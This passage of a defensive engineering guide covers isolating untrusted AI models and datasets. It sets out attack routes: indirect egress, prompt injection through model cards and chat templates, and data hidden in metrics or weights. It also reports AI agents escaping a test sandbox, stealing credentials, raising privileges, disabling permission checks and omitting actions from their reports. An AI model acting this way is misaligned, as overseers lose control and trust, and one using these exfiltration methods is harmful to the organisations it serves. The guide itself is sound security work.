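The post also suggests running the model once during the image build to download it. If the model is untrusted, this would run it on a machine with internet access. The image should contain only trusted software, and the operator should mount the model when the job starts.

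### Indirect egress

Indirect egress is outbound traffic relayed by a permitted service that can reach more of the network than the sandbox can. Any service that fetches things on request may be able to relay it, including web caches, link previewers and registries that download missing container images. The sandbox's own connection records show only traffic to an approved service. In July 2026, a package mirror that OpenAI had permitted as a controlled path became the way out of its test environment. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states the lesson in its title.

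An attacker can send data out without a relay if the allowlist includes a site where anyone can open an account. In the November 2026 campaign that JFrog reported, malicious models sent stolen secrets back through Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup, the payload carried its own token for writing to the attacker's repository, so removing the victim's hub token would not have stopped the upload. The attacker also ran no control server that a firewall could block.

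Five hours after the first model, the same account published another that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. This model searched for stored models and database settings, apparently on a particular model-serving platform.

JFrog had found the same method in April 2026, in a malicious package on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face*, the package downloaded its payload from a public Hugging Face repository, then uploaded stolen files to the attacker's private datasets. Both steps would have looked much like ordinary machine-learning work to a network monitor.

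ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads at the proxy. Its suggested rule covers model repositories, so it would probably have missed the April package, which used datasets. Blocking uploads to every kind of repository is safer, but it is still a fallback for jobs that have to contact the hub, and the open stage doesn't need to contact it.

### OpenAI's repairs

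On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from jobs on its research system. It also blocked their access to the package mirror, then removed the mirror from that system.

OpenAI had tried a more limited fix two weeks earlier, after agents compromised the mirror. On 5 and 6 July, it removed a login that many jobs shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the mirror and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet through a different flaw the next day.

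The new design has independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. If an attacker breaks through one layer, or an engineer misconfigures it, the other should still work. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except that some can use a cached internet service for specific tasks. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these jobs can reach.

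The design also aims to stop jobs from changing their own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers, which direct traffic from the internet to internal machines, and potentially exposed part of OpenAI's research system. A small team can do the same by setting its firewall rules on the host or in the cloud account, under an identity that no job can use. Rules inside the container are weaker because code that gains administrator rights there may be able to remove them.

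### The dispute over package proxies

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents did not need a package proxy to download software, calling it "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead would have agents send requests to a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. Keirstead also asked why any outbound traffic was possible, since high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data travel only one way.

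OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* also concludes that the safest design has no outbound path, even through a proxy. A proxy is a network service that probably processes outside data, so it can have its own flaws. OpenHands recommends a private registry that holds only the packages the agents need. This greatly reduces what an attacker can download, but the attacker could still target the registry's software if the sandbox connects to it over a network. Storing the packages in a read-only folder avoids that risk because there is no server to attack.

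OpenAI used the mirror because it wanted to give agents a usable computer, and some of their work required installing packages. The mirror let agents install them without contacting public registries directly, and made the system more reliable. OpenHands accepts that an agent that can install software can do useful work, and that a proxy is better than unrestricted internet access.

Keirstead's method would slow that work down. An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another package, then have to wait for someone to approve it. If requests are frequent, people could also start approving them carelessly. OpenAI removed the mirror but kept a cached internet service for some tasks, so its repairs don't settle the question for agents in general.

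The critics have the better argument when the job is to open an untrusted model or dataset, because the team chooses the loader before the job starts and so already knows which packages the job needs.

### Building the image beforehand

The alternative to a package proxy is to install everything in advance. Sok (2026), in *Building hermetic notebook images for Open Data Hub and Red Hat OpenShift*, describes a set of container images built under the rule that nothing downloads during the build. A team can use the same approach for its sandbox:

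1. List the packages the job needs, then use a packaging tool to create a lockfile. This records the exact version and digest of every package, including the ones that other packages depend on. Keep it in version control with the build script.
2. Download those files on a machine that holds no private data, and check their digests. Choose prebuilt packages where possible, because building a Python package from source can run its author's code.
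3. Build the image with the network off, using only the downloaded files. Python's installer, pip, has a setting that rejects any package without a recorded digest (`--require-hashes`) and another that ignores online indexes (`--no-index`).
4. Record the finished image's digest and use that, not a tag, to start each job.
5. Run the image with no network interface. Turn on offline mode as well, so that missing files produce clear errors.

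The third step often fails at first because some installers download extra files as they run. These files need the same treatment as the packages. Sok pins downloads by address and checksum so the build can take them from a local cache.

The email team's conversion job needs only PyTorch, safetensors and their dependencies. A separate image for fine-tuning adds transformers. Because the images are separate, the job that handles the untrusted pickle file has less software for an attacker to exploit.

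Pinned packages don't receive security fixes until someone updates the lockfile. The team could do this every week, and also as soon as a fix is released for a loader or decoder it uses. Each update produces a new image, and the team should check that it correctly converts a known harmless file before using it.

### Logs, metrics and result files

Malicious code in a sandbox with no network access can still hide data in its output. The attacker can recover that data if the output later reaches a place they can read, such as a public bug report or a published model.

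Logs are the easiest outbound channel to overlook because many systems automatically send them to a central service. Docker's default logging driver also sets no size limit, so a job can fill the disk, and a limit of 1 MB is plenty for the checkpoint conversion. The launcher should keep the log on the local machine, remove control characters and show it as plain text. If a log viewer displays image URLs as images, an engineer's browser may contact the attacker's server as soon as the page opens, and the URL can contain stolen data.

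Many training scripts send metrics, such as accuracy and loss, to a hosted tracking service while they run. In a sealed sandbox, the script can write them to a file instead, and a trusted program can upload them afterwards. That program should accept only a fixed number of entries, each with an expected name and an ordinary number.

Size limits stop bulk theft, but a short secret can still leak. If a job reports three metrics at each of 100 steps, rounded to three digits, those 300 numbers can encode about 370 bytes, enough for ten Hugging Face tokens.

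Result files can hide far more data. Changing only the last bit of each of the 109 million weights in the email team's model could hide almost 14 MB without changing the file's size or, probably, the model's accuracy. If untrusted code has run alongside the customer emails, the team should treat the resulting model as confidential and never publish it. For other results, a person should review a small sample before anything leaves the team.

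## Coding assistants that read untrusted files

The email team's sandbox has no credentials and no network, but the engineer who runs it probably uses a coding assistant, an AI agent that reads files and runs commands for a developer. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on such agents, explains that they usually work in the developer's own workspace and can complete long tasks without help. If the engineer asks why a downloaded model won't load, the assistant will typically read the repository, run the loading script and try changes until the model loads.

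A coding assistant that reads untrusted files can undo most of the isolation. An assistant started in the usual way has the engineer's permissions, saved logins and internet connection, and it may act on hostile text that survives conversion to a clean format.

### Prompt injection through artifacts

*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives the engineer's request and the file's contents as one stream of text. Markers show where each part came from, but the model can still treat a line in the file as a request. During intake, an assistant may read at least seven kinds of text that the publisher controls or influences.

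| Input | Why the assistant reads it | How it can carry an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset rows | To learn what the columns contain | One row among thousands addresses the assistant |
| Model card (the repository's description) | To find out how to load the model | It presents an unsafe setting as an ordinary requirement |
| Setup instructions | To install what the model needs | They name a script or package that the attacker controls |
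| Code comments | To understand the publisher's code | They describe a harmful step as necessary maintenance |
| Error messages | To repair a failed load | The publisher's code or file names supply part of the message |
| Configuration files for assistants | Many assistants load them automatically | They add standing instructions, tools or start-up commands |
| Outputs of the model under test | To judge the model's quality | The weights or the chat template make the model print instructions |

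A filter that removes instructions would also remove much of the email team's dataset, because ordinary emails are full of requests. The classifier should learn from these messages, such as those that ask the reader to open a link or forward a file.

Effective prompt injections rarely look like attacks. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted hostile material in 23 coding tasks without changing the user's request. In one task, maintenance notes presented emptying a job queue as part of a repair. In another, the instruction file that the assistant loads with the project described a change to a privileged registry as routine. Some attacks didn't need to persuade the model. For example, one task required the assistant to install a package that ran the attacker's code during installation.

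A malicious model card needs little disguise because many honest ones also recommend risky settings. The security company Checkmarx criticises major vendors for making `trust_remote_code` so common that people expect to turn it on. Attackers also publish skills, packages of instructions that extend an agent. The Next Web (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries across Hugging Face and ClawHub, the largest repository of skills, and said that some of the entries hijacked agents to mine cryptocurrency.

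### The models that malspark found

Attackers had used this method on Hugging Face by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes malspark's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. It found five malicious models in GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are these downloads, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers compromised. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the scan found about one malicious model per 45,000 GGUF repositories.

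Three of the five targeted coding agents. They were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads between them according to ThreatRoundup. The attack works in four steps:

1. Someone uses the model to run an agent that has access to PowerShell, a Windows command line.
2. The user sends a message containing a phrase that begins many ordinary questions.
3. The chat template adds a fake system instruction to the text the model reads. The user never sees it.
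4. The instruction tells the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the attack succeeds only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Loading the model does not trigger the attack.

These templates affect only an agent that runs on the downloaded model. An assistant that uses a hosted model, such as Claude, doesn't apply them to its own conversations, but it may read the replies of a model it is testing. That is a risk with the other two models, whose templates opened every reply with the command to install a Windows trojan hidden in the model file.

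The attacker uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless versions of those two templates, then replaced the templates on the 26th. A team that pinned the earlier version would have avoided the command, but its copy would still have contained the dormant trojan.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day, KIberblick found one of the agent-steering files still available on Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy had the same digest as the file in malspark's analysis. A team that records digests during the fetch stage can recognise such a copy even if its name has changed.

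### When an assistant fixes a failed load

An assistant can also weaken the sandbox without reading any hostile text. For example, when `transformers` won't load a model that needs custom code, the error message includes the setting that would allow it, and an assistant told to get the model working may turn it on. The assistant can also turn off PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction or ask for network access to download a missing file. Each change may take only one line, and once the model loads, the engineer may never look at the change.

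That fix would have started the credential stealer in the November 2026 campaign that ThreatRoundup reported.

The advice an assistant finds online often favors enabling remote code, too. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for NeMo AutoModel, a tool for loading and fine-tuning models, suggests enabling it if upgrading doesn't help. llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* records a change that enabled this setting in a script, partly to avoid a confirmation prompt. Both are reasonable when the user trusts the publisher, but an assistant may apply the same fix to a file from a stranger.

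No published study appears to measure how often assistants enable remote code, unsafe pickle loading or the network after a failed load. In the closest study, *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents simple tasks and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer existed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something of at least medium severity, such as searching unrelated folders, weakening access controls or emailing a stranger. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found only one action of that severity.

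The overall rate probably overstates the risk from a failed load. In the most similar test, agents had to run a Python script that needed a missing package. With GPT-5, the four main agent systems took only six medium- or high-severity actions in 72 runs. But a permission error is closer to what a sandbox produces when it blocks something, and in 72 runs with that error, agents raised their own privileges, or tried or planned to, 22 times. The test machine let them become administrator without a password, which an intake sandbox should never do.

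*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found no unsafe deserialization in code that several models wrote from scratch, but it didn't test what the models do when the safe method fails.

Newer models may be more careful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, reports that, to finish users' tasks, the model in rare cases worked around broken permission checks and in very rare cases started helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, but most completions don't involve a blocked task, so the rate after a failed load could be much higher.

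### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic publishes detailed injection results for its models. The table combines figures from summaries of those results by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026) with results from Zhu and colleagues, who used the open model GLM-5.2 in six assistants.

| Model | Test conditions | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
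| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
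| Claude Opus 4.8 | General benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 | Two coding tasks, a second model reviewing permission requests | 10 runs per task and assistant | 29.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | The same tasks, every action approved automatically | 10 runs per task and assistant | 95.6% | Zhu and colleagues |

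The table can't be used to rank the models because the rates measure different things. The figures for GLM-5.2 count each harmful effect separately and come from tasks that presented the attacks as part of the requested work. The results for Opus 4.6 are more informative because they compare the same model in two settings. It resisted every attack in a narrow coding environment but failed most of the time in a graphical one, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

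Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model.

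Even a 2% success rate is too high for an assistant that holds valuable credentials. If 100 hostile artifacts each gave an attacker 15 attempts under Gray Swan's conditions, about two would succeed against Opus 5. A dataset with thousands of rows can hold many more attempts. A better model reduces the number of attacks the sandbox has to contain, but the team should still assume that some will get through.

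### Two ways to use an assistant safely

The team can run the assistant inside the same kind of sandbox as the loader, or keep it outside and show it only structured summaries.

An assistant inside the sandbox works under the same limits as the loader, with an extra folder for its own scripts. It can run almost any command without asking for approval, because there is little to steal or damage.

Zhu and colleagues found that blocking the network cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%. The assistants' pass rate on checks of their legitimate work also fell by 24.5 percentage points, but 161 of the 162 lost passes came from checks that required a network connection. On checks of local code, passes went from 437 out of 480 to 436. The open stage already works without a network, so blocking it should have little effect on intake work.

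The whole assistant has to run inside the container, including the agent program that calls the language model. Many products confine only the commands that the assistant starts. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) modelled one of its test configurations on these products. Commands could write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and had no network access. But they could read anything on the disk, and the agent program was unconfined. In such a setup, a hostile instruction could cause a command to print a saved login. The agent program could then send that login out through a tool that has network access.

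Summaries are safer but less useful. A script in the sandbox opens the artifact and reports only numbers and values from a fixed list. For the email team's checkpoint, the report might give 201 arrays, 109,486,085 weights and an error code for "function outside the allowlist". The publisher chose the function's name, so the report leaves it out unless it is on a list the team wrote. Dataset columns become "column 1" and "column 2" for the same reason. This is enough for an assistant to choose a conversion script, but not to debug a strange file format. The team could use summaries for routine files and a sandboxed assistant for difficult ones.

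Scripts that a sandboxed assistant writes are untrusted too. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes seven versions of a container system for small coding agents. In the first version, the host installed a package the agent had written, and the installation ran the agent's setup script outside the container. Anything the assistant produces should therefore go through the release stage, and a person should read its code before running it elsewhere.

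### The connection to the language model

Most assistants send each request to a model on a provider's servers, which a sealed sandbox can't reach. A broker, like the one that can supply private files, can make this one connection. The assistant passes its requests to the broker through a mounted socket, and the broker follows a few rules:

- It sends requests to one address, that of the model provider.
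- It adds the team's API key and discards any key in the request. Otherwise, hostile code could supply the attacker's key and leave stolen data in the attacker's account with the same provider.
- It accepts only the fields needed for a text conversation. It rejects features that make the provider open a web address, run a tool or store a file.
- It limits the size and number of requests.

The rule about web addresses closes an indirect route to the network that is easy to miss. In the third version of the system in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the containers passed all 98 of the project's own security tests. Independent reviewers then found that the model server would fetch any web address named in a request, so the agent could use it to reach the network. The next versions added and then tightened a request filter, and the reviewers found no high- or medium-severity problems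 in the final version.

The provider still receives whatever the assistant sends, including text that hostile code has planted in the conversation. The team should therefore keep customer emails out of any sandbox that has a broker. It could avoid the connection by running a small model inside the sandbox, but that model would probably be easier to mislead and worse at the work.

### Settings, remote code and repository files

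The assistant should not be able to change the launcher or the limits it sets. If a job needs more access, the assistant can stop and report this, but a person has to change the launcher's settings.

Loader settings are harder to protect because an assistant that can edit a script can also turn off `weights_only` in it. This does limited harm in a disposable sandbox but is dangerous if the edited script later becomes part of the normal pipeline. The team can keep the production conversion script read-only and require a person to review any change to it. Searching each change for `trust_remote_code`, `weights_only` and `allow_pickle` would catch the most likely problems, though not every way to load a file unsafely.

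A fetch stage that refuses Python files still protects the team if an assistant enables `trust_remote_code`. A person who decides the team needs the code can read the files and add their digests to an approved list. The approval covers only those exact files, and the assistant can't extend it to a newer version.

The fetch stage should also remove configuration intended for assistants, such as `AGENTS.md` files and hidden settings folders. The engineer should start the assistant in a folder that the team owns and mark the artifact as untrusted if the product has such a setting. Zhu and colleagues tested this setting in five assistants. Gemini CLI did not start in any of its 40 runs, so it carried out neither the attacks nor the legitimate work. The other four still completed all the legitimate work, and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. About half of the attacks probably still worked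 because an assistant can read the same hostile text by opening it as an ordinary file.

### Default sandboxes in three assistants

Many assistants have good security controls that users must turn on. Zhu and colleagues examined ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 products and confirmed 205 implementations, of which 109 were off by default. Defaults differ considerably among three widely used command-line assistants. The defaults in this table follow the vendors' documentation from late 2025, so a team should check the version it uses.

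| Assistant | Default protection | Weakness for intake work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | In a version-controlled folder, commands can write only to the workspace and have no network; the assistant asks before going further | Commands can read most of the disk, including saved logins |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Asks before editing files or running most commands; a sandbox for commands is optional | Without the sandbox, an approved command has the engineer's full access |
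| Google's Gemini CLI | Asks before editing files or running commands; a sandbox is optional | Without the sandbox, an approved command has the engineer's full access |

Codex CLI has the strongest default of the three because it doesn't depend on the engineer noticing a bad command. But none of these defaults removes the engineer's credentials from the machine, so each product still needs an outer sandbox for untrusted artifacts.

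Lists of forbidden commands add little protection against a determined attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which an automated tool found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, forbidden-command lists did better, cutting attack success by 40.4 percentage points. The results probably differ because the automated tool searched for gaps in each list. A list of permitted commands cut attack success by 48.1 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests and reduced legitimate work by only 1.5 points, but permitted commands can sometimes do forbidden things indirectly.

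### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

The best argument for approval prompts is that, in Zhu and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time when a reviewer checked each request and 95.6% of the time when every request was approved automatically. Automatic approval also raised the share of legitimate work completed from 77.1% to 95.4%, which explains why people use it. However, the reviewer in that test was another language model, which checked every request equally thoroughly. An engineer who has already approved 50 harmless commands that morning will probably pay less attention to the next one.

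The llama.cpp change shows that people may remove a prompt that keeps interrupting them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* also describes a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse. The reviewers found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. They propose letting the agent work on staged changes, which a person can inspect all at once and undo.

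A sandbox makes this choice easier because most commands inside it don't need approval. If an assistant asked for approval 20 times in each of the email team's 50 daily intake jobs, the team would get 1,000 prompts a day, too many to read properly. If the team required approval only for remote code, and its models needed such code as often as Hugging Face repositories in general (1.74%), it would get about one request a day. The rate could be several times higher for new text-generating models, but a person could still review each request carefully.

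Tighter restrictions may also reduce coding agents' performance less than engineers expect. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested agents under increasingly strict company policies and found that hardening did not reduce performance uniformly. Most of the additional failures came from agents that used up their budget or finished with a wrong answer. An error message that names the blocked action and includes an instruction to stop could prevent some of that wasted effort and discourage the improvised workarounds that Jha and colleagues recorded.

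An approval request should come from the launcher rather than the assistant, because a misled assistant may describe a dangerous action as routine. For remote code, the request should show the publisher, the full commit hash, the files that would run and any changes since the last approved version. The default answer should be no, and the job should end if nobody replies.

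## Checking that the isolation works

A conversion job runs normally whether or not its sandbox is isolated, so a mistake in the settings won't show up in everyday use. The team has to try forbidden actions from inside the sandbox before opening anything untrusted, then watch for the same actions in every real job.

### A complete intake job

Suppose a team wants to adapt a stranger's model to describe photographs. The checkpoint is a 14 GB PyTorch file with 7 billion two-byte weights, and the dataset is a 30 GB archive of 200,000 images. The team rents a virtual machine with eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and a 150 GB disk. A hardened container is enough because the machine has no cloud role, its metadata service is off and the team will delete it afterwards.

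The times and storage in this table are illustrative. They assume downloads at 100 MB per second, a disk that reads and writes at 500 MB per second, and cores that each decode 50 images per second.

| Step | Work | Time | Storage in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | Run the acceptance probes with harmless input | 5 minutes | Almost none |
| 2. Fetch | Download both artifacts at full commit hashes and record their digests | 8 minutes | 44 GB |
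| 3. Open the checkpoint | Recompute the digest, load with the restricted loader, write safetensors | 2 minutes | 58 GB |
| 4. Open the images | Decode every image and save it as 224 by 224 plain pixels | 9 minutes | 88 GB |
| 5. Check | Run the release checks in a new container | 3 minutes | 88 GB |
| 6. Release | A trusted machine collects and signs the output, then the team deletes the rented one | 8 minutes | None |

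The whole job takes about 35 minutes. The trusted machine collects the files itself, so the rented machine never needs a credential for the team's storage.

The configuration below is for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a written description. It defines separate jobs for the checkpoint and the images, so a flaw in an image decoder can't damage the converted weights.

```yaml
x-sandbox: &sandbox                 # settings that both jobs share
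  image: intake@sha256:<digest>     # the exact approved image, not a tag
  pull_policy: never                # don't download an image at start-up
  network_mode: none                # loopback only
  # runtime: runsc                  # gVisor, if the machine holds other work
  user: "65532:65532"               # unprivileged; must own the output folders
  cap_drop: [ALL]                   # no administrative permissions
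  security_opt:
    - no-new-privileges:true        # Docker's system-call filter stays on too
  read_only: true                   # protects the loader and its libraries
  tmpfs:
    - /tmp:size=1g,noexec,nosuid,nodev
  cpus: 8
  pids_limit: 256                   # counts threads as well as processes
  ulimits:
    core: 0                         # no copies of memory on disk after a crash
  restart: "no"
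  logging:                          # stays on this machine, 1 MB at most
    driver: local
    options: {max-size: "1m", max-file: "1", compress: "false"}
  environment:                      # the complete list of variables to pass
    HOME: /tmp
    HF_HUB_OFFLINE: "1"
    TRANSFORMERS_OFFLINE: "1"
    TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD: "1"
    HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD: "::"
    AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID: ${CANARY_ID}          # canary with no permissions,
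    AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY: ${CANARY_SECRET}  # new for every job

services:
  checkpoint:
    <<: *sandbox
    command: ["python", "-I", "/opt/job/convert_checkpoint.py"]
    mem_limit: 36g                  # two copies of the weights need 28 GB
    memswap_limit: 36g              # the same value, so no swapping to disk
    x-time-limit: 10m               # Docker ignores this; the launcher enforces it
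    volumes:
      - {type: bind, source: /intake/checkpoint, target: /in, read_only: true}
      - {type: bind, source: /out/checkpoint, target: /out}  # own 20 GB volume

  images:
    <<: *sandbox
    command: ["python", "-I", "/opt/job/decode_images.py"]
    mem_limit: 12g
    memswap_limit: 12g
    shm_size: 1g                    # for the eight decoding processes
    x-time-limit: 30m
    volumes:
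      - {type: bind, source: /intake/images, target: /in, read_only: true}
      - {type: bind, source: /out/images, target: /out}      # own 40 GB volume
```

Each output folder is on a fixed-size volume because Docker doesn't limit how much a job writes to a mounted folder. The image script also rejects any picture with a declared size above 50 million pixels, which would take about 150 MB to decode.

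### The acceptance test

The team runs the probes with this same configuration, except that it changes the command and puts harmless files in the input folder. A probe that used a separate test configuration would show only that the test configuration works.

| Probe | Expected result | What another result means |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the name of a public site | An immediate error | The job can reach a name server, which may carry data out |
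| Connect to an outside address by number, over IPv4 and IPv6 | "Network unreachable", immediately | A connection means open egress. A timeout suggests that the container has a network interface and relies on a firewall |
| Connect to the metadata address | The same | Any reply, even a refusal, means that the job can reach the service and may be able to get the machine's role |
| Connect to the Kubernetes interface | The same | "Forbidden" means that the network is open and only the account's permissions protect the cluster |
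| Connect to neighbouring services, such as a database, a package mirror and the host itself | The same | A connection may offer indirect egress. "Connection refused" also shows that a network route exists |
| List the names of the environment variables | The names in the configuration and a few that the image sets | The launcher, the image or Docker's proxy settings added a variable. Docker copies proxy settings into containers, sometimes with a password |
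| Look for token files, saved logins and mounted sockets | None | Someone added a mount, or Kubernetes supplied its automatic token |
| Write to the input folder, the system folders and the loader's libraries | An error each time | A read-only setting is missing, so one job could tamper with the next |
| Use more memory than the limit | The kernel stops the process and the host keeps responding | The limit is missing, or the job is swapping to disk |
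| Run past the time limit | The launcher stops the container | The launcher isn't enforcing the limit, so a hostile job could run indefinitely |

The probe for environment variables should print only their names, because printing the values could copy a real secret into the log. To test the time limit, the team can temporarily set it to 30 seconds instead of waiting for the real one to expire.

Every network probe also needs a control, which is the same probe run from an ordinary container where it should succeed. Without a control, a probe of a database that is switched off would fail to connect and so pass the test, even if the sandbox blocked nothing. The rented machine's metadata service is off, so the control for that probe has to run on a machine where the service is on.

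A Kubernetes job usually depends on a network policy for its isolation, so a timeout is a normal result when a connection is blocked. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale recommends checking from a throwaway pod that the metadata service's credentials are out of reach. The team should run the network probes as soon as the pod starts and again a minute later, in case the policy takes effect late.

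The test needs repeating whenever the image, cluster, network policy, kernel, container engine or machine type changes. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several changes made over days or weeks that seem unrelated to each other or to security. The test takes five minutes, so the launcher can run it on every new machine and stop before opening an artifact if any probe fails.

### What 300 passed runs prove

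Suppose the team runs the full test 300 times and it passes every time. If the sandbox failed at random in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the random failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

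In a service that opens 50 files a day, a bound of 1% still allows one unprotected job every two days. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real jobs. If all 300 runs took place on one machine, they don't show whether the isolation works on another machine with a different network plug-in.

Repeating the same tests can miss a gap that an attacker would search for and find, and the sandbox may fail every time someone uses that gap. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July 2026, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, its agents had reached the public internet using a different flaw in the server. Repeating the three failed requests 300 times would probably have given the same result each time and missed that flaw.

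AI agents make such searches easier. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* estimates that an agent can try 500 approaches where a human attacker might try five. The most useful addition to the fixed probes is therefore to have a person or an agent spend a day looking for a way out of a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models for this. Each escape route found can become a new probe, but finding none in a day doesn't prove that none exists.

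### Watching real jobs

A few simple alarms can cover an intake job because its task is so narrow. A correct loader reads one artifact and writes one output. It doesn't start a shell, read paths that usually hold credentials, or try to connect to anything, so each of these actions should raise an alarm even if the sandbox blocks it.

Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends similar alarms for machines that process datasets. It also suggests watching for tools that download files or decode hidden programs, and for any later use of stolen credentials. It advises keeping these alarms on even when an approved dataset runner or coding assistant triggers them. In July 2026, the hostile commands at Hugging Face ran under a legitimate worker's identity, so exempting that worker from the alarms would have exempted the commands too.

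The alarm for credential paths matters most for datasets. The first theft at Hugging Face was a file read that didn't start a shell, and an alarm on that read could have gone off hours before the agents ran their first command.

Some Python packages start helper programs when a script imports them, for example to find a system library. To reduce false alarms, the team should first run a file known to be harmless, note what its loader does, and permit only those exact actions. Offline mode also reduces false alarms from Hugging Face's libraries.

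The monitor has to run outside the container so that hostile code can't switch it off. Stronger isolation makes this kind of monitoring harder. A monitor on the host records gVisor's own requests to the kernel rather than those of the program inside, and it captures even less of what happens in a microVM. gVisor can report the program's actions itself, but a microVM needs a monitor in the guest, which an attacker with root there could disable.

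### Recording a loader with Dyana

Dyana is a free tool that opens a file in a Docker container and records what happens. According to its developer, Dreadnode, it records GPU memory, file access, network requests and security events. The security events come from Tracee, which observes activity in the Linux kernel. Dyana's entry in the Ecosyste.ms software directory lists more than 40 kinds of event, including code that runs without a file on disk and attempts to inject code into another process. The container has no capabilities or network access, and its memory and processes are limited.

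Dreadnode provides separate loaders for models, pickle files, Python scripts and several other types of file. Three details affect how a team should use them:

- The default time limit is 60 seconds. Reading a 14 GB checkpoint takes about half of that on the example machine, so the team should raise the limit to let the model finish loading and run.
- A low-memory option starts the model without loading its weights. It would probably miss a payload in the weights file, so it doesn't suit a check for malicious pickles.
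- The loaders for installing Python and JavaScript packages require a network. The team should run them only on a disposable machine that holds no data.

Tracee needs broad access to the host's kernel, which is another reason to use a disposable machine. By default, the model loader runs the model on one example sentence, so the recording won't include code triggered only by a particular date, image or phrase. Dyana is most useful for examining a suspicious file or learning what a normal load looks like.

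### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake secret that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. The example configuration includes a cloud key that belongs to an empty account and has no permissions. Nobody on the team has a reason to use it, so any entry for it in the cloud provider's log means someone found it and got it out of the sandbox.

Each job needs its own canary key so that an alarm identifies the artifact responsible. The key should look ordinary and be where an attacker would look first, such as in the environment variables. The team should use the key once from outside the sandbox to confirm that the alarm works.

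A canary can reveal a leak that the monitor missed, such as a secret that left in a log or result file. But the alarm comes only after the leak, and only if the thief tries the key. The release stage can also search outputs for the canary's text, although this catches only careless attackers. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs at Hugging Face found just 25% of the stolen secrets because the agents had split, compressed and scrambled the rest.

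A canary would probably have worked well against the July intrusion, because the agents tested a stolen pair of cloud storage keys before they ran any code on a worker. If those keys had been a canary, Hugging Face might have had a clear warning that day.

Unexpected use of a real credential is also a valuable signal. Kaspersky notes that the agents used credentials for an internal machine from an outside machine, which a simple rule could have caught. The agents also registered 181 devices with a single key without triggering an alert. According to ZenML, Hugging Face has since added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

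### The warnings in June and July 2026

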